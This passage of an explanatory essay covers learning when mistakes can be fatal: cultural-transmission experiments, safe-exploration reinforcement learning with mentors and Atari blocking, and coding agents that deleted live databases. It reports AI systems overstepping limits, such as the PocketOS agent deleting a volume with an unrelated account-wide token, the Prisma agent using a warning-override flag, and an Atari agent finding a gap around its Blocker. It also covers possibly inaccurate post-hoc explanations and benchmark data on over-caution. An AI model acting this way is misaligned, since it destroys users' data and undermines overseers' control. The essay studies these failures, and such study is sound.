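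Miu and colleagues call this the *refinement paradox*. All the agents were better off in a population with highly refined behaviours, but refining did not usually benefit the agent that did it. The best entries got around this by refining selectively. The winner, *farsightpolymorph*, refined only under restricted conditions. When it estimated that the behaviours around it were already highly refined, it copied one and kept using it. Another successful entry refined only when an agent was old and had fewer rounds of payoff left to lose.

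Miu and colleagues also tested agents that copied one behaviour at random and then used it for life. These blind copiers did worse than the clever refiners when most behaviours were still crude, because they were likely to copy a poor one. But they could take over a population whose behaviours were highly refined, because almost anything they copied was good. Miu and colleagues suggest this could help explain why humans, who live among highly refined techniques, readily copy things they don't understand.

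The tournament made copying safer than it often is in real life. Refining a behaviour always improved it, and the improvement kept its full value when the environment changed. A trusted technique could therefore become somewhat less rewarding, but not dangerous. In real life, a good rule for picking mushrooms can become dangerous when someone moves to California. In a version of the tournament with several populations, agents that had just moved tended to copy the residents, because what they had learned elsewhere was out of date. A mushroom picker who moves could similarly learn from a local club.

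### Which bait to use, or which fish to catch

Agents in the tournament could copy what others did but not their reasons. The fishing experiment in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* let people pass on either actions or reasons. The 1,093 players were split into 12 groups, each with six generations of about 15 people. Each player read a message from someone in the previous generation, fished 12 times, and could then edit the message for the next generation. The first generation instead read a message that named either the best bait or the best fish.

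Each bait caught one kind of fish 90 per cent of the time and another kind 10 per cent of the time. In half of the groups, this never changed. In the other half, the baits swapped fish between generations without the players knowing. The same kind of fish was more valuable throughout.

Players saw which fish they caught and a market price, but the price didn't help them work out the fish's true value or judge the bait. The researchers knew the right bait and were more likely to pass on messages from players who had done better at choosing it. Messages could therefore improve without the players knowing which ones were good.

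By the last generation, 96 per cent of messages in the stable groups mentioned bait and only 24 per cent mentioned fish. In the changing groups, 79 per cent mentioned fish, but 80 per cent also mentioned bait. About two-thirds of those bait messages described how to catch the valuable fish instead of just recommending a bait. This information was often out of date by the time the next player read it, which may be why only the stable groups clearly improved over the generations.

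A simplified version with two baits shows how much each kind of advice helps. One player always uses the recommended bait. Another knows only which fish to aim for, so she picks a bait at random. If her first catch is the wrong fish, she uses the other bait for the remaining 11 tries. The table gives the average number of valuable fish each player would catch in 12 tries.

| Advice | Baits work as before | Baits have swapped fish |
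|---|---|---|
| Use this bait | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Catch this fish | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The bare rule does slightly better while conditions stay the same, because the player doesn't have to use any tries to find the right bait. It does much worse when conditions change. A player who knows what to aim for can notice that she is catching the wrong fish, but a player who knows only the rule has no reason to stop following it.

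A reason can also explain why a method works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a hypothetical example of people who put hawk feathers on their arrows because they think hawks' speed makes the arrows fly well. Later, someone realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral on the arrow, and that twisted turkey feathers would work even better. People who knew only the rule about hawk feathers would not have thought of turkey feathers. Those who believed the explanation about speed might have tried feathers from another fast bird.

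An explanation of this kind could have helped cooks in Bandundu, where cassava crumbs kept more cyanide after longer soaking because they dried too quickly. A cook who knew that the pulp had to stay damp long enough could have avoided this without testing the food on anyone. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none, as with Henrich's imaginary mother, who thinks processing only serves to remove the bitterness.

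### If a wrong try could kill

In the fishing game, trying a bait at random makes sense because a player who picks the wrong one loses only a catch. If the wrong bait killed whoever used it, half of the players who knew only which fish to aim for would die on their first try. Players who knew only the rule for which bait to use would all survive if the baits worked as before, and all die if the baits had swapped. Knowing the aim is therefore much less useful when exploration is deadly. Players would need a way to check the rule before using it, such as an explanation of how the bait works or advice from someone who had fished there recently.

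Improvement by trial and error has the same problem. A chain that makes 25 random tries has a 93 per cent chance of finding an arrangement in the best tenth. If a different tenth were deadly, the chain would also have a 93 per cent chance of trying at least one deadly arrangement. Reasoning would probably matter more than it did with the wheel, because it could reduce deaths by steering people away from bad options. But it might not help much near the best solutions. In Saral and colleagues' second experiment, the most rewarding arrangements were close to ones where the wheel did not roll at all, which made further improvement harder even though a failure used up only one try.

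Participants in the wheel experiments also saw almost immediately how well each try had worked, whereas people get almost no feedback about a slow harm like chronic cyanide poisoning. The fishing experiment is closer to this, since players couldn't see the real value of their catch. But its messages improved because researchers who knew the right answer chose which ones to pass on, a role that nobody in a village can fill.

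Warnings may survive retelling better than other kinds of knowledge, but false warnings would benefit just as much as true ones. The 2024 review by Derex and colleagues reports that when people retell written stories along a chain, negative information survives better than positive information. Large language models show many of the same biases when they summarise such material.

None of these experiments removed a participant from the chain for making a bad choice. A version of the wheel task could end a participant's turn as soon as the wheel failed to roll, and pass on nothing they had learned. Saral and colleagues' second task would suit this well, because its best arrangements are so close to ones that fail. Participants might then settle on safer but worse arrangements without ever discovering the better ones.

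## Learning algorithms that ask a mentor before a dangerous step

Computer scientists have studied the case that the wheel experiments left out, in which one bad try can permanently end learning. Most learning algorithms handle this case badly because they find out what an action does by trying it. Some researchers have therefore designed algorithms that can ask a mentor for help, and have proved how well they perform under assumptions that real mentors and dangers don't always meet.

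### Why ordinary algorithms fall into traps

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes its current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Researchers often judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collected and what a reference policy, such as the best possible one, would have collected. In most of the theory, an algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero as it keeps running.

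Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example where no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. An agent has two actions. In one environment, the first action earns a point at every step, and the second leads to a *trap*, a state that earns nothing and that the agent can never leave. In another environment, the effects are swapped. Without other information, the agent can't tell which environment it is in until it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

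Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent goes back to the start at regular intervals. A common version of the first assumption is *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Many algorithms with good guarantees include some random exploration, and Kosoy points out that these eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent picks one of its four actions at random on 1 step in 100, and one of the four is always fatal. Its risk is only 1 in 400 per step, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 8 per cent.

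Developers can sometimes let an agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulation. But a simulation may leave out details that matter in surgery or rescue work, and the agent will then first encounter them when lives are at stake.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that the problem remains even under a much more lenient standard than low regret. They studied *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next. The standard is lenient because an agent caught in a trap can still meet it by eventually doing as well as the trap allows.

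Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. They assume that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings rewards that stay close to the maximum forever, a condition they call No Heaven.

Here, an "incapacitated" agent is one that can no longer destroy itself, whatever it does. The theorem covers any event, including the agent's own destruction: the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about. A chess program can never destroy itself, and it works perfectly well. But an advanced agent in the real world, such as an autopilot, would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself.

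The proof resembles a childhood worry of one of the three, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and was bothered that he could never safely find out. Suppose an agent has jumped off something 100 times without any special result, and then gives up jumping. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st jump. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment can't ignore this one, so it has to jump again. The same argument applies after 101 jumps, and to every other sequence of actions the agent keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 5 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is under 1 per cent (0.95^100), and with endless attempts it falls to zero.

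One of the three discussed the result in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader objected that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which people can safely disregard. The author replied that we are only *pretty sure* they won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection still limits what follows from the theorem, which applies to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal everywhere. A practical agent can do without that guarantee.

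An agent can instead weigh the odds and stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns half a point. A second action either never earns anything, or earns nothing until some unknown step and a full point at every step from then on. The agent initially gives a 50 per cent chance that the second action never earns anything and a 25 per cent chance that it earns a point from the first step. Each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. On a scale from 0 to 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn a point drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

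Weighing the odds seems sensible, but the result depends on what the agent believed at the start. The forum post's author points out in the discussion that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of initial beliefs, so this method doesn't guarantee that an agent will be cautious in the right places. The post's advice is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." It recommends that a trusted person or system explore on the agent's behalf instead.

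### Handing over control

Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, which they call Mentee. It starts with a range of hypotheses about its environment and how its mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

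Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that Mentee cares mostly about a limited stretch of the future.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps.

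Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it can still wrongly conclude that a fatal action is the best one and take it without asking.

Each hypothesis that Kosoy's agent considers describes both the environment and what an advisor would do in it. The advisor must never step into a trap, and in every state it must have at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take the intended action under one of them, the agent lets the advisor act instead. Suppose the agent is about to turn left, and under one remaining hypothesis the advisor never turns left because there is a trap that way. The agent hands over the decision even if it considers this hypothesis unlikely, unless its probability has fallen below a small threshold.

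An agent using this method can do better than its advisor, because it learns which of the safe actions is best. Where every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random meets the conditions. Kosoy proved limits on the agent's regret and the number of times it delegates. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its average regret per step falls to a tenth, and the limit on delegations grows only tenfold. But the proof requires a finite list of states, actions and hypotheses, and an agent in the real world will probably never be in exactly the same state twice.

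### A person who blocks the fatal move

Before these proofs, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had tried more direct help in *Trial without Error*, with agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched an agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and replaced every catastrophic move with a safe one. Each time, the agent also received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours of play.

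Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each Atari game they used to treat as a catastrophe, because nothing that happens in these games is a real one. Without oversight, agents caused that outcome more than 10,000 times in every game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
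| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents that lost many points for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, had far fewer catastrophes but never stopped altogether. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting, from one in a billion up to 0.3. When Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, the attempts became rarer or stopped, so the agent had apparently been forgetting the danger. It rarely made the move, so it got little new evidence that the move was bad, much as a village can forget a warning once nobody falls ill. The Blocker did not forget, because it had finished learning.

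In Road Runner, the agent had a reason to get past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level and score more points than it could on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others in the game, and the Blocker presumably failed to recognize the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but did not stop every death.

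The agent tried many things at random and repeated whatever scored well, so it was likely to eventually find any gap in what the Blocker had learned that led to points, even without setting out to fool it. A learner with no incentive to find such gaps would be easier to protect.

The experiments also covered only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer could move the paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone. But a player may lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game much better to catch that mistake. Similarly, someone who didn't recognize death caps could watch a family eat them and see nothing wrong until hours after the meal.

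### Multiplying the chances of survival

Blocking reduced deaths in Road Runner 50-fold, but that is not enough if a single death is unacceptable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made survival itself the agent's objective. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff, *μ*, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of these payoffs:

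*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a nearly perfect average, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, it would have to keep its risk to about one in a million per step.

In this model, regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all *T* steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as *T* grows, whereas the usual standard is only that average regret per step does. An ordinary algorithm could make 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, and it would count as improving because its error rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if any of those mistakes could be fatal, the million-step run is more dangerous.

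The agent never sees its payoffs. In real life, people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*, which means that an answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any other input *x*′:

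|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

The constant *L* sets how quickly an answer becomes unreliable as inputs get further apart. If *L* is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, using one input's answer for the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

Even with this assumption, an agent cannot, in general, safely let its rate of asking fall towards zero. If it does, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, meaning that the agent is almost certain not to survive although the mentor is certain to.

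To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 100 times in a million steps. It knows the safe action for at most 1 per cent of the sections and guesses in the rest, so it takes the risky action on nearly half a million steps. Each risky action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of surviving all the steps is about 4 in a million.

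### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The agent can do much better if the answers follow a pattern. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a set of candidate policies that the agent knows, and that this set is not too flexible. They measure flexibility in two standard ways. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can assign every possible combination of two actions. The *Littlestone dimension* is a stricter measure for cases where an adversary may choose each input. In the negative example, both grow without limit because every section can have its own answer.

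The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, and sees which action it recommends.
2. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. Before it acts on a recommendation, it looks for the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action. If nothing is similar enough, it asks.

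The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. If the agent makes 50 mistakes in its lifetime, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, the total added risk is at most 0.05 per cent. Plaut and colleagues proved that with this algorithm both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows. When a single number describes each input, making the run 1,000 times longer reduces the upper bound on regret to roughly a tenth, apart from a slowly growing factor.

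An agent can often stay safe by doing nothing useful, but people want more from it than survival. In their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which includes the self-driving car example, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Such an agent moves through an unlimited number of states, some of which it can never leave, and it can never start again. The researchers calculate its regret by imagining the mentor and the agent starting separately from the same state. If the mentor reaches a good state and stays there while the agent gets stuck in a bad one, the agent's regret grows with every step.

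The agent follows much the same rule as before. It acts on its own when its state resembles one where the mentor chose the same action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Some of these definitions include drifting into states that the mentor would have avoided. An agent that rarely drifts visits much the same states as the mentor and acts similarly in them, so it collects nearly as much reward.

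Plaut and colleagues proved that both total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, under these assumptions:

- The mentor has a fixed policy and, when asked, shows the action it would take in the current state. The policy need not be the best one.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Either this set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the states don't cluster too tightly.
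- Local generalization holds for what happens next. If the agent uses the mentor's action from another state, the probabilities of reaching each following state change by at most *L* times the distance between the two states.
- The agent observes its state completely and can measure exactly how far it is from the states it has asked about.

The guarantee becomes weak when describing a state takes many numbers. With *n* numbers, the upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). The table shows this power for different values. It leaves out constant factors, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

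| Numbers describing a state | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, although a good summary of it might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that a stock of recorded examples could save the agent from asking about every region of the space.

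### A mentor who is wrong

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, even an agent with no regret has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes projects have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if there is no such mentor, it may be better not to go ahead.

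Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but only if the advisor never steps into a trap. The agent takes the advisor's actions as evidence of what is safe. If the advisor unknowingly does something that causes harm years later, like eating badly processed cassava, the agent will treat that as safe too. The advisor's experience elsewhere also doesn't help if the dangers have changed. For example, a mushroom picker who has never made a mistake in Guatemala could teach an agent in Oakland to pick death caps.

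A mentor can also act safely without knowing what would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think that if the mentor can recognize bad moves in time, blocking them, as Saunders and colleagues did, is the better method because it interferes least with the agent. But in a complicated environment, a mentor may avoid some disastrous sequence of actions only because nobody would think to try it. If the agent proposed the first step, the mentor might see no reason to object. A cook who has always waited two days before baking her cassava would be safe to copy, but she might well approve a shortcut whose harm she has never seen.

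### Dangers that look familiar

Local generalization fails when a small difference matters a lot, such as the one between an edible mushroom and a deadly lookalike. An agent that measured similarity by colour and shape would not ask about a death cap if the mentor had approved a similar white mushroom. Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder example with spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 millimetres usually carries about the same risk of cancer as one of 3 millimetres. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would misjudge it.

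They answer that the two spots would not be similar under a better description, one that took account of the jump. The agent doesn't need this description itself, but it needs a reliable way to tell how close a new state is to earlier ones. For mushrooms, that would mean knowing which features separate the deadly species from the edible ones, which is a large part of what an expert knows. The proof assumes that the agent can reliably recognize unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem in machine learning.

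Researchers can't simply drop the assumption. If every departure from the mentor's choice meant catastrophe, however similar the situation was to earlier ones, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible even for some sets of policies that an ordinary algorithm can learn.

### The cost of asking

Saunders and colleagues calculated how much of a person's time their method takes. The person needed 0.8 seconds to judge a frame of Pong, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes, so the person had to watch for a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had been that careful from the start, it would have produced so few examples of what to prevent that the person would have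 had to watch for about 110 days to collect 120.

Games with rarer dangers would take even longer. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms. They suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent was in familiar territory. But an algorithm that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which again raises the problem of recognizing unfamiliar situations.

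*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several later robot systems that try to make better use of each intervention. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger uses estimates of novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the robot can learn that something was wrong even if the person's correction was poor. In most such systems, a person still has to watch the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup. This saves labour, but the second agent could also have blind spots, as the Blocker did.

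The mentor can also be a language model, which is cheaper to ask than a person but not free. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent estimates how much a piece of advice would help, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the cost of asking. If the margin is right, every question it asks is worth the cost, and its only mistakes are failing to ask when it should have. This suits tasks where bad or missed advice reduces reward only slightly. Where an error could be fatal, adding the margin would be safer, because the margin is likely to be widest in unfamiliar situations, and subtracting it would discourage the agent from asking where it knows least.

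An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studied an agent that abstains whenever an input looks too unfamiliar, and found that it can learn to do well if enough of what it meets is close to what it already knows. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be better than abstaining. It is then like the band that refuses all twenty unknown plants and never learns that most of them are food.

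### Where the mentor's knowledge came from

An agent with a mentor doesn't have to learn by fatal mistakes, but the mentor must have learned somehow. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can already do, the necessary knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it to the algorithm. People often can't put all of it into words or formulas, so it helps to have a person available. This argument doesn't cover tasks that nobody has done before.

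Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to a parent's. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but won't break her neck. By adulthood, she should be able to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A commenter on the forum post adds that toddlers left to themselves would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles and dangerous plants.

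Parents learned much of what they know about deadly dangers from their own parents, and some of that knowledge comes from other people's deaths. No mentor can have learned this way about the disasters that concern Bostrom, because those disasters would leave no survivors.

People can recognize some dangers before anyone has been harmed. Saunders and colleagues note that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them, because they understand how such substances behave. An agent with a good enough model of its world might similarly work out which actions would be catastrophic. But it would have to build that model by exploring only the safe parts of the world, and the model could be wrong about the rest.

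Learners can also draw on mistakes that almost killed them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. A rat can also learn this way, after a nibble of poisoned bait makes it sick once. Plaut and colleagues' agent can't, because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

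## Language-model agents and actions that cannot be undone

A *language-model agent* is a system that uses a language model to operate software tools, and can edit files, send email, make purchases or delete a database. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals, warnings and accounts of disasters, so the agent can identify deleting a database as dangerous without having done it. Yet agents have deleted several organisations' live data since July 2025, and in tests they often take actions they would describe as risky if asked.

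### What an agent knows, and what it can't have read

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap between what nine language models know about risks and how they act. They started with 328 records of agents taking risks with simulated tools, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether the files were important, and turned each record into three tests.

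| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether the action, described in general terms, is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of the agent's actions is risky | 60–88% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and carry on safely | 5–26% |

The knowledge test included only risky cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed. The execution scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong and passed a model only if it got the highest safety score. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Still, they were much better at spotting a risky action than at avoiding it, and the gap was not noticeably smaller for the more capable models.

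General warnings also leave out local facts. A manual can warn against deleting a live database, but it can't identify which of a company's databases is live. Some local facts are not written down. For example, everyone on a team may know that a server labelled "test" now runs part of the real service. A model's training text also ends at some date, so it contains no warnings about systems that appeared or changed later.

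The engineer Alexey Grigorev nearly lost two and a half years of data because of a missing local fact, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He managed the website of an online school with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". In February 2026 he changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When his coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, ran Terraform, the program found no state file and began creating everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

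He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the new file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, on the grounds that this was cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. But the old file listed the live site, so the command removed the site, its database and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

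The agent had given Grigorev one useful warning, to kehis new project separate from the school's site, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent announce the "destroy" command and let it go ahead because the reasoning sounded logical. He blames himself for relying on the agent too much.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In the best-known case, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A deletion in April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the company hosting the data published detailed accounts.

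The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on 24 April:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when it found that some login details didn't match.
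2. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
4. It sent one deletion command through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs give the company instructions.
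5. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Within nine seconds the database was gone, and so, apparently, were its backups.

The agent had written instructions not to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule did not literally cover a storage volume, but anyone who understood the reason for the rule would have applied it there too.

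When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it afterwards, when it had the rules and the record of events, so it may be a plausible reconstruction rather than an account of the actual cause. It is more certain that the agent didn't check three local facts: the volume held live data, the token was valid for the whole account, and a deletion through the API took effect at once.

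Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the sequence of events but disputes some of the blame. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and later recovered all the data. Before then, Crane had believed the backups were lost, restored a three-month-old copy, and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

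Railway's dashboard already let people undo a deletion for 48 hours. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the same delay now applied to deletions through the API. It also delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. A software company can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible, whereas nobody can make a death cap less deadly. This protects customers from every agent, including agents that have never encountered the PocketOS story. Some actions, such as leaking a password, still can't be undone.

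Grigorev instead stopped letting his agents run Terraform commands, and he now reviews each plan and carries out every deletion himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and an automatic nightly test checks that one of them can be restored.

A badly written warning can even lead an agent to the dangerous step. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which an agent was asked to add one field to a database and ended up deleting 87 tables. A settings file pointed to the live database, and the database tool did not check for this. The tool stopped the agent with a warning about data loss, but the error message included the option for ignoring such warnings, and the agent used it.

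### Recognising a danger without avoiding it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside three models with publicly available weights to find out why recognising a danger doesn't prevent the action. They presented the same situations in two ways. In one, the model had to say whether to allow or block an action that broke the rules. In the other, it had to choose its next action from options that included the forbidden one. In some cases the model answered "block" but still gave the forbidden action a higher probability than the alternatives.

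The model's internal activity still contains information about the danger when the model turns from judging to acting, which counts against the possible explanation that it loses track of the danger at that point. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the danger from the model's internal activity while it judged, then applied the classifier unchanged while the model chose an action. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the classifier ranked them correctly 76 to 88 per cent of the time at its best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

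The researchers then altered the internal activity to push each model towards answering "block". This strongly changed the model's judgement but hardly changed its choice of action. At the main strength tested, the push had only 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on the choice as one designed to change the action directly. If agents in real use work the same way, teaching them more warnings, or telling them to criticise their own plans, may do less than people hope. But these were fairly small models choosing from a fixed list in a simulated workspace.

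Tang and colleagues had a separate copy of the same model review each action before it was carried out. The reviewer used a summary in general terms and could reject the action. The pass rate on the execution test rose from 18 to 80 per cent for Claude 3.5 and from 5 to 45 per cent for Llama 3.1. A checker can therefore help even if it has the same knowledge as the agent, because judging an action is a different task from choosing one, and a model can be better at it.

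### When agents ask, and when they should

A test of caution has to count unnecessary questions and refusals as well as dangerous actions, or an agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many came in pairs that differed in one detail. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a thumbnail to the bin or delete it permanently.

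The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was made irreversible. But many still acted where at least two of the three human annotators would have stopped.

| Model | Acted when annotators would not | Did not act when annotators would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 26% |

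The annotators were computer science students who often disagreed with one another, so these figures measure differences from their opinions, which may not all be errors. All the models in the table were too cautious at about the same rate, but they differed much more in how often they were too bold.

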